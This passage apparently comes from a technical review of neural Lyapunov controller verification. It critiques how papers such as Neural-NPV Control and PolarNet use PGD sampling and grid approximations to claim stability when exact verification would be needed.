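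*Neural-NPV Control* (Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues, 2026) sets a much weaker standard. The paper covers systems whose physical properties change over time, such as a drone in varying wind. A controller passes the PGD test if no more than about 1% of the samples violate the Lyapunov condition. With a million samples, about 1% did, or roughly 10,000 counterexamples, although one is enough to disprove the condition. The 1% also doesn't measure how much of the region is unsafe, because PGD moves its samples towards violations.

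Every simulated trajectory converged in their tests too, but they describe only one pattern of change over time for each system, and a robust region has to work for every permitted pattern. They tested empirically because their region is defined using the largest value of V over all permitted conditions, and existing verifiers don't directly support a maximum in that definition. During training they approximated this maximum on a grid of 10 or 27 conditions. A grid can miss the largest value, so the approximated region may include states that don't belong in it.

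Other recent work also relies on searches. *PolarNet* (2026) describes a common scheme in which a controller is "considered stable" once the search for counterexamples finds none. That conclusion is justified if the search used an exact solver that ran to completion, but not if it used PGD. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) combines PGD with particle swarms and a generative network that proposes counterexamples. Particle swarms are a gradient-free method in which many candidate states move towards the best ones found so far.
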